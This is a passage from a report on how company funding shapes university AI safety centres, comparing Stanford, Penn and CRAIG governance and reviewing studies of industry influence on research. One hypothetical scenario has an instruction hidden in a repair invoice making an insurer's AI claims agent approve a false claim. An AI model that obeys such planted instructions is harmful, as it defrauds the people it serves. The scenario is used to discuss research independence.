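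The board can choose from a wide range of subjects. The call covered liability for injuries caused by AI, regulation, effects on workers' health and skills, AI's energy use, security, and auditing. Of the four projects CRAIG funded for 2026–27, three concern the security or control of AI agents. The fourth is about how lean management, a method for cutting waste in business processes, could help companies apply responsible AI on a larger scale. All four lead researchers are at Ohio State, three of them in computer science.

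This looks like the portfolio that companies would choose, because many are starting to use agents and need to secure them. But it doesn't prove that members passed over other subjects. Perhaps nobody sent in a strong proposal on liability, or the board judged the agent projects more likely to succeed within a year. CRAIG could settle this by publishing the titles of the losing finalists.

| | Stanford | ASSET's option to choose a proposal | CRAIG |
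|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the proposal | Faculty, sometimes after a member's suggestion | Faculty | Faculty, after meeting with members |
| Who decides whether to fund it | Faculty | The company that would pay | Members, by vote |
| Members' rights before publication | None under the affiliate policy | Not stated on ASSET's page for companies | They can review papers and request a delay |
| Inventions | No rights for members | Not stated on ASSET's page for companies | The universities own them and members can get a licence |

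### NSF's limits on members' power

CRAIG's members vote under rules from the National Science Foundation. NSF's *Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers Program (IUCRC)* gives a full member one vote and an associate half a vote. A company can buy several memberships but can't hold more than two full members' worth of votes. CRAIG keeps these proportions but gives full members two votes and associates one.

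If all 11 listed members paid the full rate, each would have about 9 per cent of the votes. A company that bought a second membership would have about 17 per cent. It couldn't win a vote alone, though it might need only a few allies.

NSF also forbids any voting method that lets one member fully fund its own choice of project, because it regards that as contract work. Without this ban, a company paying CRAIG's full fee of $50,000 could use it to fund a project of its own, since that amount would pay for a project at the lower end of the usual range.

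Under NSF's standard contract, the *Membership Agreement*, the board only recommends projects. But NSF's *Joining a Center*, a page for prospective members, says the board "ranks and selects" them, and CRAIG uses similar language. Professors could presumably reject a recommendation, but they would need the same members to renew their memberships a few months later.

CRAIG welcomes public bodies and non-profits as well as companies, so in principle a consumer group could join as an associate for $25,000 and vote on which AI risks to study. But all 11 members on its current list are companies.

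NSF's rule for some conflicts of interest is stricter than Stanford's. If a centre's researcher founded a company, runs it or is its main shareholder, the company can join but can't vote, and the researcher must disclose this in writing to the centre's director and advisory board. The voting ban doesn't apply if the researcher only consults for the company.

The standard agreement protects the researchers' right to publish, but any member may review a paper first. A member that wants to delay publication has to ask in writing and give a reason. NSF leaves blanks for the request deadline and the maximum delay. An older agreement from Southern Methodist University in Texas gave companies 60 days to ask and allowed a delay of up to a year.

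Some delay is sensible, because a university may need time to apply for a patent before a paper makes an invention public, and a company may need time to fix a security hole before attackers read about it. But a few weeks or months would often be enough for a fix. In a year, a company could replace the faulty system, and its customers would learn of the danger only after they had stopped using it. The agreement doesn't let a member block a paper permanently or change its conclusions, though researchers may soften a draft after a member complains.

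The universities own any inventions, and every member can have a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence if it pays patent costs. UIDP's *Background IP in University Hosted Industry Consortia* (2022), a set of slides about another centre in the scheme, explains that each member pays a share of these costs. Members can also use the centre's software for free, and can sell it or an improved version if they pay a limited royalty.

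A centre can choose more open terms. One version of the agreement makes all software open source and bars patents on it. Another puts member-funded work in the public domain, but only after members have had a chance to review it. CRAIG promises its members early access to its intellectual property and a royalty-free licence. If CRAIG patented a method for auditing AI agents, a company outside the centre might have to pay to use it, which could slow the spread of a useful safety tool.

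### One awkward proposal at three centres

Suppose a software company is a member of a university AI safety centre and sells insurers an AI agent that handles claims. A professor at the centre suspects that an instruction hidden in a repair invoice could make the agent approve a false claim. The professor wants to test the product and publish the results.

At Stanford, a member company can complain about a proposed study but has no vote on it. The professor might still drop the proposal before anyone else hears of it, if a study likely to upset a member doesn't seem worth the trouble. If the professor goes ahead, the director could refuse to spend members' pooled fees on it, although the professor might find a grant elsewhere. The company could also refuse access to its agent. The team could then test a competitor's agent or build an imitation, but neither would show that this company's customers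 are at risk.

Once the Stanford team has results, the affiliate policy gives the company no right to see the paper before publication or to delay it. The researchers could grant such a right in a separate agreement in return for access to the product. The company can still decline to renew its membership after publication, and the next professor with a similar idea would then know that the last paper had lost the programme a member.

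Under the Penn option, the company receives the professor's proposal along with several others and can choose a different one without having to object to the professor's. An insurer that was thinking of buying the agent might still pay for the study. A competitor might too, but it would be hoping for a bad result.

The software company might also choose the project itself, since a sensible manager would want a doctoral student to find the flaw before a fraudster exploited it. But if the early results were embarrassing, the company could decline to pay for a second year, and the student would need other funding to finish. Its agreement with the university would determine whether it could delay the paper.

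At CRAIG, the proposal could fail when the leaders and members choose finalists or when the board votes. The company couldn't block it alone. Some of the other members probably use similar agents and would like to know about the flaw, but they might hesitate to pay for a study of a fellow member's product because their own could be studied next.

The professor would have a better chance with a tool for testing claims agents in general. AgentFuzz, the CRAIG project that automates attacks on AI agents, is similarly general. The members funded it even though it might reveal faults in their own systems, which is some evidence against the fear that a vote blocks all uncomfortable research. However, a tool that each company can run in private is much less threatening than a paper about a named product.

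If the board approved the project, an industry adviser would help the team get data and keep the work in line with members' priorities. An adviser from the software company could give the researchers the real agent to attack, but could also steer them towards parts the company already knew were secure. Every member could then review the paper and request a delay. The award would last one year, so a follow-up study would need another vote.

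Stanford's design gives professors the most formal protection, but its failures would be the hardest for an outsider to detect, because no one records the studies that professors decide not to propose. CRAIG gives companies more opportunities to intervene, but it could publish how many finalists the board rejected, how often members asked for a delay and how long each delay lasted.

### How well Stanford's rules have held

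Stanford hasn't always enforced its rules. Every programme was supposed to have the approval of the dean of research, but Arthur Bienenstock, then the dean, wrote in *Industrial Affiliates Program Revisions* (2006) that "in practice this requirement has not been uniformly followed". The document described the changes that followed an internal audit in 2005.

His memo required every existing programme to complete a new approval checklist, which the university's contracts office would review. Each school or department that sponsored a programme had to publish the programme's members, benefits and fees, and use approved wording on intellectual property in any signed agreement. It also had to appoint an employee to coordinate its programmes, whom the dean's office would train every year. Fundraising staff were not to accept money for an unapproved programme.

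The last measure was probably the most effective, because a professor who ignored a form would still notice if the money didn't arrive. Stanford's current rule on late renewals works the same way.

Bienenstock didn't report how many programmes had operated without approval, or whether companies had influenced any research. The lapse was administrative, but it matters because the dean could hardly check that faculty were choosing a programme's topics if nobody had asked the dean to approve it.

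*Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019), published in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, found large differences in how the programmes worked. At the Natural Gas Initiative, a company paying $250,000 a year got a permanent seat on the governance board, which helped set research priorities and recommended projects for initial funding.

A company's seat on a centre's board is compatible with Stanford's policy if the board only advises and the faculty decide. The seat also gives the company a regular place in the discussion, which a member in a cheaper tier wouldn't have. The Stanford safety centre's top members had something similar in 2024, through its Board of Advisors.

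The journalists also contacted 18 faculty members at the Stanford AI Lab about its affiliate programme, which then charged $200,000 a year. Each of them was unaware of the programme, didn't reply or declined to comment. The university relies on its faculty to protect their independence from member companies, and professors can't do much to protect that independence if they don't know the programme exists. The responses aren't evidence of wrongdoing, since professors ignore student reporters for many reasons.

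The newspaper reported no case of a company dictating a topic or suppressing a result. It also had to correct its claim that one programme lacked the working website the policy requires. Two Stanford professors it interviewed wanted clear information about funding rather than a ban. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, warned that company money can distort research agendas, even subconsciously, but thought the partnerships could produce good work if the funding rules were transparent. Rob Reich, a political scientist, said outsiders should be able to see what conditions are attached to the funding.

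Stanford has shown that it can cut off a member. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, belonged to many of the university's affiliate programmes until Stanford imposed a moratorium on research funding from the company. According to The Stanford Daily, Kam Moler, then dean of research, told faculty in October 2019 that Stanford needed time to write policies that would keep work with Huawei within federal rules. A violation could have put the university's federal funding at risk.

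Professors affected by the moratorium calculated that it had cost about $6 million to $7 million in gifts meant to support students. Later that month Moler sent faculty a list of six actions on foreign research relationships, including a review of the affiliate programmes.

Stanford gave up Huawei's money to protect a much larger source of funding, the US government, and not in response to any claim that Huawei had interfered with research. The case therefore shows that Stanford will give up company funding when keeping it could cost the university more. It doesn't show what Stanford would do if a member quietly pressured one professor, because the university might then lose nothing by ignoring the pressure but would lose funding if it refused the member's money.

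### Stanford HAI's promises of independence

Stanford HAI has published more about its independence than the safety centre says about its own in its prospectus. In *Independence and Influence*, HAI says no outside entity sets its research agenda or determines the outcome or publication of its research. It also says it seeks money from as many sources as possible so that it doesn't depend on one.

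Under Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy*, donors can't dictate research topics, although a gift's terms may limit its use to an area of research. The institute also refuses any donation or donor condition that might compromise its work or restrict what its researchers say. Elsewhere, Stanford HAI extends the same protection to researchers' own funding relationships and says it tells all its financial supporters this.

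The distinction between a topic and an area is important here. A donor that restricts a gift to "AI in finance" leaves researchers free to study how banks' models discriminate against customers, but one that restricts it to "using AI to detect fraud" has in effect chosen the question and ruled out such work. HAI would have to judge how narrow an area can be before it becomes a topic.

Stanford HAI's own marketing also complicates its promise. *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025), the brochure for its largest corporate members, quotes Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, praising the programme for "customizable, project-based collaborations". Dean and HAI may both be right, because a company can help to shape a project without setting the whole institute's agenda. But the promise is about the institute as a whole, and a company's influence is more likely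 to show in individual projects.

HAI's statements are useful because researchers can cite them when a donor asks for too much. But they are weak evidence of what happens in practice, since any institute would say the same. A list of any gifts HAI has refused, with the reasons, would be more persuasive.

### Does sharing the cost protect researchers?

The best argument for affiliate programmes is that no single company pays for everything. A professor with only one sponsor could lose the laboratory's whole income if that sponsor dislikes a finding. A programme with 30 equal members loses about 3 per cent of its fees if one leaves, so its director can afford to ignore that member's complaints.

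Stanford requires an affiliate programme to have at least two members, which prevents a private arrangement between one company and one professor. But in a programme with only two members, either company could take away half the fees by leaving, which would also put the programme below the minimum and at risk of closure. Members therefore have the most power over the smallest programmes, such as the Stanford safety centre's.

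CRAIG has more members but a much higher minimum. Under NSF's rules, a new centre with several universities needs the equivalent of three full members for each university, so CRAIG's four universities would together need the equivalent of 12, and at least $600,000 a year in fees. CRAIG lists 11 companies, which would leave it at least one member short unless it has government or other members not on that list, or NSF agreed to different terms.

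A centre below the minimum gets a second year to recruit. After two consecutive years below it, NSF can withhold money or end the award early. NSF's standard support for a new centre with four universities is up to $600,000 a year in total. A member that pays CRAIG $50,000 could therefore put far more than that at risk by leaving, even though it has less than a tenth of the votes. NSF created the minimum to make sure that industry wants the research, but it also makes a centre more dependent on each member.

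Sharing also doesn't counter interests that all the members have in common. A truck maker and an insurer would disagree about whether to study sensors or claims, but they might easily agree that a project on making companies pay more for injuries caused by AI should wait until next year. No company would have to pressure anyone, because each could vote for the project it found most useful and liability would never reach the top of the list. Stanford's faculty can choose such a subject without winning a vote, while CRAIG's professors would need to persuade the companies or get a grant from somebody else.

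## Does company money change what researchers study, find or disclose?

Suppose a professor tests truck software at a university centre where a truck maker is a paying member. The company's money could lead the professor to study faulty sensors instead of who should pay for crashes, to present a mediocre result as a good one, or to publish a paper without mentioning that the truck maker funds the centre.

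The best evidence on whether company money changes researchers' conclusions comes from medicine. Studies of AI and social media research have mostly counted topics and financial ties, which is easier than judging whether a finding is slanted.

### The comparison with tobacco

Much of the debate about company money in AI research goes back to a comparison with tobacco companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) described how US tobacco companies responded after scientists linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the companies placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also set up a research fund, which by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

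Most of the tobacco companies' money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and sought research into other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was good, but it also helped the companies in court. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received grants.

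Abdalla and Abdalla argued that technology companies' gifts and grants could work in the same way as tobacco companies' funding. The money could improve a company's image, make a university reluctant to criticise it, steer researchers' questions and help the company find sympathetic academics. They didn't claim that the companies intend this. They had no records from technology companies comparable to the internal tobacco company documents that lawsuits exposed.

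A study of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto counted a professor as having a direct tie if any of 14 technology companies had ever given them a grant or award. Of the 149 professors with enough public information to tell, 77 (52 per cent) had one. The true figure for all 267 could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of the other 118 had company funding, to 73 per cent, if all of them did.

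Under a broader count, which added company funding during a professor's training and any past job, internship or consulting, 84 per cent of the professors with known histories had industry ties. An internship 20 years ago counts the same as a grant last year, so the figure shows how closely the field and the industry are connected, but not whether a particular professor is under any pressure.

Abdalla and Abdalla were especially concerned about professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Of those with known funding, 58 per cent (19 of 33) had received company money directly. The share was the same among all professors working on AI (48 of 83) and lower in the departments as a whole. Companies may therefore have been funding AI researchers in general rather than singling out ethicists.

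When some early readers objected that peer review would protect research from a funder's influence, Abdalla and Abdalla replied that medicine had peer review too, and nobody there considered it an adequate defence against tobacco money. This is a good reply, because reviewers who find mistakes in a paper still can't review the studies that nobody paid for.

The comparison with tobacco is easier to criticise, and Abdalla and Abdalla concede that it is imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much harder to show that an algorithm has damaged society than to show that smoking has killed someone. They chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" in academics who saw no problem with company money. That may get readers' attention, but it also encourages them to assume the worst before seeing any evidence.

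The companies that fund AI safety centres also have different incentives from tobacco companies, which couldn't make cigarettes safe and so gained from research that hid the danger. A truck maker gains from finding a fault before it causes a crash. A chatbot developer may be somewhere in between. It would like to fix a flaw that lets criminals misuse its model, but it might not welcome a study showing that the chatbot's most popular feature is addictive.

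Researchers still use the comparison. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses it to argue that demands for more evidence can be a way to delay regulation. Abdalla and Abdalla also worried about companies sponsoring conferences. Wang's *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) found that 168 of 172 leading conferences had company sponsors at some point between 2000 and 2024.

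### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what researchers at companies and universities publish. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities, including Stanford and Berkeley. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the team divided credit according to each institution's share of the authors. The team used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

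Safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly of models that weren't yet in use. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that appear once a model is in use. Papers containing these words made up 4 per cent of the companies' output and 6 per cent of the universities'. The overall gap is small, but there are larger differences between subjects, which are clearer when the counts are converted into rates.

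| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 16 | 8 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Companies published about twice as often as universities on hallucinations, the false statements that make a chatbot less useful to its customers. They published only a third as often as universities on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. One would expect this if commercial interests guide the choice of topic. But some of the numbers are very small, including only eight company papers on misinformation, and the search would miss a paper on persuasion that used a different word for it.

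Strauss and colleagues compared researchers by employer, not by funding source. A Stanford professor with a large Google grant counts as a university researcher, so the study can't show whether company money changes what professors work on. It does suggest which subjects a company might prefer to pay for.

Company money may not be the only reason researchers focus on models before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute this focus partly to concern about catastrophic risks, and say this concern spread into universities through centres such as CHAI and Stanford HAI. Philanthropists provided almost all of CHAI's money, so a centre without company members can also have a funder with strong views about what matters.

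Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little" co-authorship between the companies and the universities, but give no figure. Other studies have found more. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. About a quarter had both company authors and authors from elsewhere. Yamauchi and Katsurai's figure for two general AI conferences was about 9 per cent. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author a single employer and looked only for links between five companies and six universities, so they would miss a paper by Stanford and Nvidia.

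*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It counts a paper as company-funded if its acknowledgements mention money from a business. The company-funded share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

Gnewuch and Ruas measured breadth by the academic fields each paper cited. Company-funded papers directed 77 per cent of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75 per cent for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72 per cent for papers with no declared funding. Company-funded research was slightly narrower, but a gap of two percentage points with public or non-profit funding is weak evidence that companies narrow research.

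The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity", because company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them. But the tendency to cite papers with the same type of funding was even stronger among publicly funded papers, and so was the tendency of unfunded papers to cite one another.

Gnewuch and Ruas found a much bigger difference in citations. The median company-funded paper had 86, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and ten for those with none. Company money may pay for better research, or companies may choose researchers who are already well known. Either way, other researchers are more likely to build on the topics that companies support.

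The method may miss affiliate programmes altogether. The acknowledgements of Torc's truck study with Stanford name the company. But if a paper's acknowledgements name only the centre, a database cannot show that part of the money came from a member company.

The clearest sign of a skew in topics comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) sorted 295 papers into five subjects by the sources they cited. Ties to technology companies were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave.

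An AI safety centre could check its own papers for a similar pattern. For example, company ties might be common in its research on malicious users but rare in its research on whether products are dangerous when used as intended.

### Do funded studies favour the funder?

Many medical studies test the same thing, whether a product works, so reviewers can compare their results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) did this for drugs and medical devices. It was a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and covered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors.

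The abstract of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* gives a risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results, so sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to find that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 other studies had a favourable result, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

Sponsored studies were also less likely than other studies to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results, with a risk ratio of 0.83. If 90 out of 100 other studies drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones would. This estimate comes from only six papers and has a wide margin of error (0.70 to 0.98).

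Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks for poor methods couldn't explain the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how the question is framed, how the study is designed and analysed, and which results are reported. For instance, a company could compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one, which would be unfair even if every measurement were accurate.

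The review doesn't show how much sponsorship exaggerates a product's benefits. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 of the papers examined the size of the effect, but their results varied, and the reviewers couldn't combine them because the papers reported their data differently. Some of the difference between sponsored and other trials may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

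Researchers who test AI models have at least as many choices to make. Suppose a chatbot complies with a harmful request 3 per cent of the time. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. A paper could accurately report either figure as the safeguard's failure rate, and its funder would probably prefer the lower one.

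Drug researchers often have to register a trial before it starts, which makes it harder to change the outcome they measure afterwards. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that journals don't typically ask for registration of technology research, even when it tests effects on health.

They give an example from Meta. When the company's researchers studied whether its platform improved well-being, they counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 per cent of the time. Academics and Meta researchers used a stricter standard to study the 2020 US election. They found a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.5 per cent of the time, but the figure rose to 7.6 per cent after the researchers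 adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. They therefore treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the standard used for well-being.

The stricter standard was reasonable, because a team that tests many outcomes will find some differences by chance. The two studies had different designs, and nothing in the example shows that anyone chose a standard to please Meta. But the example shows that an ordinary technical choice can determine whether a paper reports an effect.

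A company can also change the conditions of a study. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the election research, and the journal's reviewers didn't know about them. Bak-Coleman's group compares this to fitting filters to a factory only while somebody is measuring its pollution. An AI developer could similarly tighten a filter, perhaps for unrelated reasons, while a professor was testing its model, and the professor might never find out.

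There are also reasons to expect less bias at AI safety centres than in drug research. A drug trial tests the sponsor's product, and a bad result can cost the company a fortune. Most papers from a safety centre don't evaluate a member's product. A faster way to verify neural networks, for example, wouldn't favour Torc over another truck maker. Drug companies also often design their own trials and hold the data, whereas Stanford's members have no formal control over study design or data.

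The truck study is closer to a drug trial, because Torc helped to pay for a test of a commercial planner. The study reported crashes that ordinary simulation had missed, so the funding didn't prevent an unflattering result. However, those crashes occurred in a simulator and showed Torc what to fix. The researchers' independence would face a much harder test if they found that customers should stop using a product already on the road.

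The medical evidence is therefore most relevant when a centre evaluates a funder's own model or product. It is less relevant to research on general methods, where a funder is more likely to influence the choice of topic.

None of the studies of AI papers described here tested whether company-funded papers reach more favourable findings. Gnewuch and Ruas measured citations, and Strauss and colleagues counted topics. Bosten and Kleinberg suggested that other researchers could use their data to check whether papers with company authors present findings differently.

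One way to test whether company money affects findings would be to collect every paper that tested the safeguards of the same version of a model. Raters who didn't know who wrote or funded each paper would score how favourable it was to the developer. If papers funded by that developer scored higher than the others, differences between models couldn't explain the gap. The study would also need to record each paper's methods, since a developer might fund only teams whose methods tend to produce mild results.

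### How often do researchers disclose their ties?

Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65 per cent of the language-processing papers had at least one author affiliated with a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. Over the whole period, it was 35 per cent at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, compared with 18 per cent at workshops.

They call each of these a conflict of interest, on the grounds that a company employee's loyalties could affect their judgement. But an affiliation is normally printed under the author's name, so the figure doesn't show that anyone hid anything. It also leaves out grants, shares and consulting, so a professor with a university address and a $1 million company grant would count as having no conflict.

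Readers can't easily learn about those other ties because the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, didn't require authors to declare competing interests. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the same researchers have to declare these interests when they publish in journals.

Declarations in journals aren't very reliable either. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) studied social media research papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several related journals. They searched public records for funding, employment or joint research that linked the papers' 1,210 authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted only ties within the journal's own disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years.

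Of the papers, 13 per cent declared a competing interest. A reader who also checked employers, acknowledgements and funding statements could have found a tie in 20 per cent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties in 49 per cent. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had at least one.

The most common tie was earlier joint research with a company's employees, which may involve no money. Some authors may honestly have thought it didn't count. The gap between 20 and 49 per cent may therefore not all be hidden funding.

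However, the search missed many company ties. For journal editors, the researchers could also check CVs, which showed that the public records had captured only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The search mostly missed gifts, shares and consulting. The study also covers only prestigious journals, where company ties may be more or less common than elsewhere.

The editors' own ties had attracted less notice. About a third of the papers with an academic editor went to one with a recent company tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it. Such an editor might be fair, but they still help decide which research on the company gets published.

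Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported in a 2025 article that Meta's research blog listed over 1,000 people who had received its grants or fellowships, while a search found only 472 academic papers that acknowledged the company's funding. The gap suggests that some of the funding went undisclosed, but comparing people with papers is crude, because a student might use a fellowship to write several papers or none.

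Casper and colleagues say that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies. The five included a Meta vice president and co-founders of AI companies. A later note in the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't list them. A policymaker deciding whether to delay regulation would want to know who might profit from the delay, though an undisclosed tie doesn't make an argument wrong. Casper and colleagues aren't neutral, because they were criticising the article's argument.

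Affiliate programmes make disclosure more complicated. Suppose a Stanford professor publishes a paper on self-driving trucks, and a truck maker pays the professor's centre but not the professor. The professor could truthfully write that no company funded the study, even if the centre used companies' pooled fees to pay for seminars, staff and perhaps a student's travel.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose company support for a centre in their own paper. Two of them belong to a University of Washington centre, and the paper states that Microsoft has given the centre money and computing credits. An AI safety centre could follow this example by giving its researchers a similar sentence that lists its current member companies.

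### Influence or selection?

Even if company-funded researchers reach different conclusions from their colleagues, the money may not have changed anyone's views. There may instead be a selection effect, in which companies fund people who already agree with them.

Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year about whether simulation is enough to show that a truck is safe. Half of them think it is and half think it isn't. A company then funds 20 of the optimists, who can now write two papers a year. Optimists now write 70 of the 120 papers, or 58 per cent, even though all the researchers are honest and none has changed position.

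The imbalance can grow because researchers who publish more tend to get better jobs, train more students and review more of their colleagues' work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article describes how this happened in research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and some of those scientists became leaders in the field.

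Company support in social media research is similarly concentrated. In the 2026 study, the top 10 per cent of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a tie to a company. Companies may seek out prominent researchers, or their support may help researchers become prominent, and the study does not establish which happened first.

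Torc probably chose Stanford's centre partly because its methods already suited the company. Selection can also happen inside a programme, when a company at Penn picks a proposal or CRAIG's members vote.

Comparing the same researchers' work before and after they receive company money would help to separate the effect of the money from companies' choice of whom to fund. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because some researchers change their topic to win the money. A lottery would be a better test. A fund with ten equally good proposals and money for five could pick five at random, then later compare what the funded and unfunded applicants studied and concluded.

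For anyone who relies on the research, selection can be as harmful as influence. A regulator who reads 70 optimistic papers and 50 pessimistic ones gets a distorted picture whichever of the two caused the imbalance. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because stricter rules on researchers' conduct won't correct an imbalance among researchers who have done nothing wrong.

### Affiliate programmes and AI safety centres

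None of these studies looks separately at affiliate memberships or AI safety centres. Abdalla and Abdalla included Stanford's computer scientists but looked at each professor's own funding and jobs, not at companies' memberships of the professors' centres. Strauss and colleagues grouped all of a university's authors together. Gnewuch and Ruas had no category for safety research, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied social media.

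An affiliate membership could influence research less than a grant does, because several companies share the cost and the fee isn't tied to one professor. But membership brings professors into regular contact with the company's staff, which a one-off grant may not. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

A better study could start from the lists of members and professors that Stanford's affiliate programmes must publish. A researcher could compare those professors' papers from before and after a company joined, and compare them with papers by similar professors at centres with no members. The researcher could check whether the professors' topics moved closer to the company's business and whether they mentioned the company in their disclosures. The safety centre is too small to give a clear answer alone, but the study could include Stanford's other programmes.

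### What would the proposed remedies fix?

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that conferences require a statement or checkbox on competing interests when authors submit a paper. This would be easy to add and would help where nobody currently asks. It wouldn't be enough by itself, because many authors in the social media journals declared nothing even when asked. More specific questions would probably work better. "Has a company paid you or your centre in the past five years?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Do you have any competing interests?"

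A public register of industry ties would help identify those that authors forget to declare or declare in only some papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) propose databases shared between journals, so that an editor could check a declaration before publication. Universities could contribute the names of affiliate programme members, the dates they joined and what they paid.

The register would need to distinguish pooled fees from direct payments. Otherwise, every CRAIG professor would appear to have ties to all 11 member companies, and readers couldn't tell which professors had received a large grant from one of those companies. Even a complete register would show only that a tie existed, not whether it had affected the research.

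Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest audits and penalties, including mandatory retraction, for authors who ignore both the questions and the register. Retraction seems too harsh for an honest oversight, because it removes a result that may be sound. A prominent correction would give readers the missing information and leave the evidence available.

Registration can help reveal unfavourable studies that were never published, which disclosure can't do. Before testing a member's product, a team would publish its method and what it would count as a failure. Others could later see whether the team had changed the plan or never reported the results. But teams can still depart from a registered plan, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe one registered study with Meta that disclosed about three dozen departures. A company that holds the data could also look at the results privately before agreeing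 to take part.

If certain topics go unstudied, researchers need another source of money or data. Strauss and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk systems share records of how people use them and what goes wrong. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. A professor could then study how a chatbot affects its users without relying on the developer's goodwill. Companies would need some legal protection before they handed over evidence of their own failures, and users would need strong privacy safeguards.

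Abdalla and Abdalla favour a more drastic remedy called sequestration, which means ending or severely limiting financial relationships between companies and researchers. This would reduce the risk that company money affects what researchers study, conclude and disclose. But they acknowledge that critical research is nearly impossible without access to companies' systems, and they hope new laws will force companies to provide it. Without such laws, a centre that cut its ties could lose the chance to test a commercial truck planner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose complete separation partly because academics would lose access to data.

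An AI safety centre could keep its members and their fees, and separate itself from companies only where the risk of bias is greatest. When it publishes an assessment of a member's product, it could pay for the work with other money and have no co-authors from companies. Torc could still help Stanford's researchers find faults in its trucks, but a different team, without Torc's money, would do any study that Torc wanted to call independent.

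## Do these partnerships change how companies handle safety?

Suppose a truck maker joins an AI safety centre, and two years later its self-driving trucks crash less often. The membership contributed to the drop in crashes only if it started a chain of five events, and each event needs its own evidence.

| What has to happen | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The company takes part | Records of meetings, staff time and joint projects |
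| Researchers do work they would not have done otherwise | Their earlier plans, or the work of similar researchers without members |
| The company uses the work | Engineers' records of running the method on their own system |
| A product or procedure changes | Two versions of the software or the rule, and the reason for the change |
| Harm falls | Crashes or other incidents, compared with what would have happened anyway |

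If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). The 70 per cent is invented, but the example shows why a company's meeting attendance and co-written papers are weak evidence about crashes.

Research can also make products safer at companies other than the member that helped pay for it. Stanford publishes its results, so a rival could read the truck study with Torc and fix its own planner. The programme would then have improved safety even if Torc had changed nothing, but few people would know, because the rival has no reason to say where it got the idea.

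### What programmes count

UIDP suggests measures that universities and companies can use to judge an affiliate programme. A company might count the money it spends, the extra research money its fee gives it access to, and the interns and graduates it hires. A university might count membership fees and the additional projects that members sponsor. The measures for professors include research income, papers and visits to companies, and those for students include internships and jobs. None of the measures shows whether a company used the research or changed a product.

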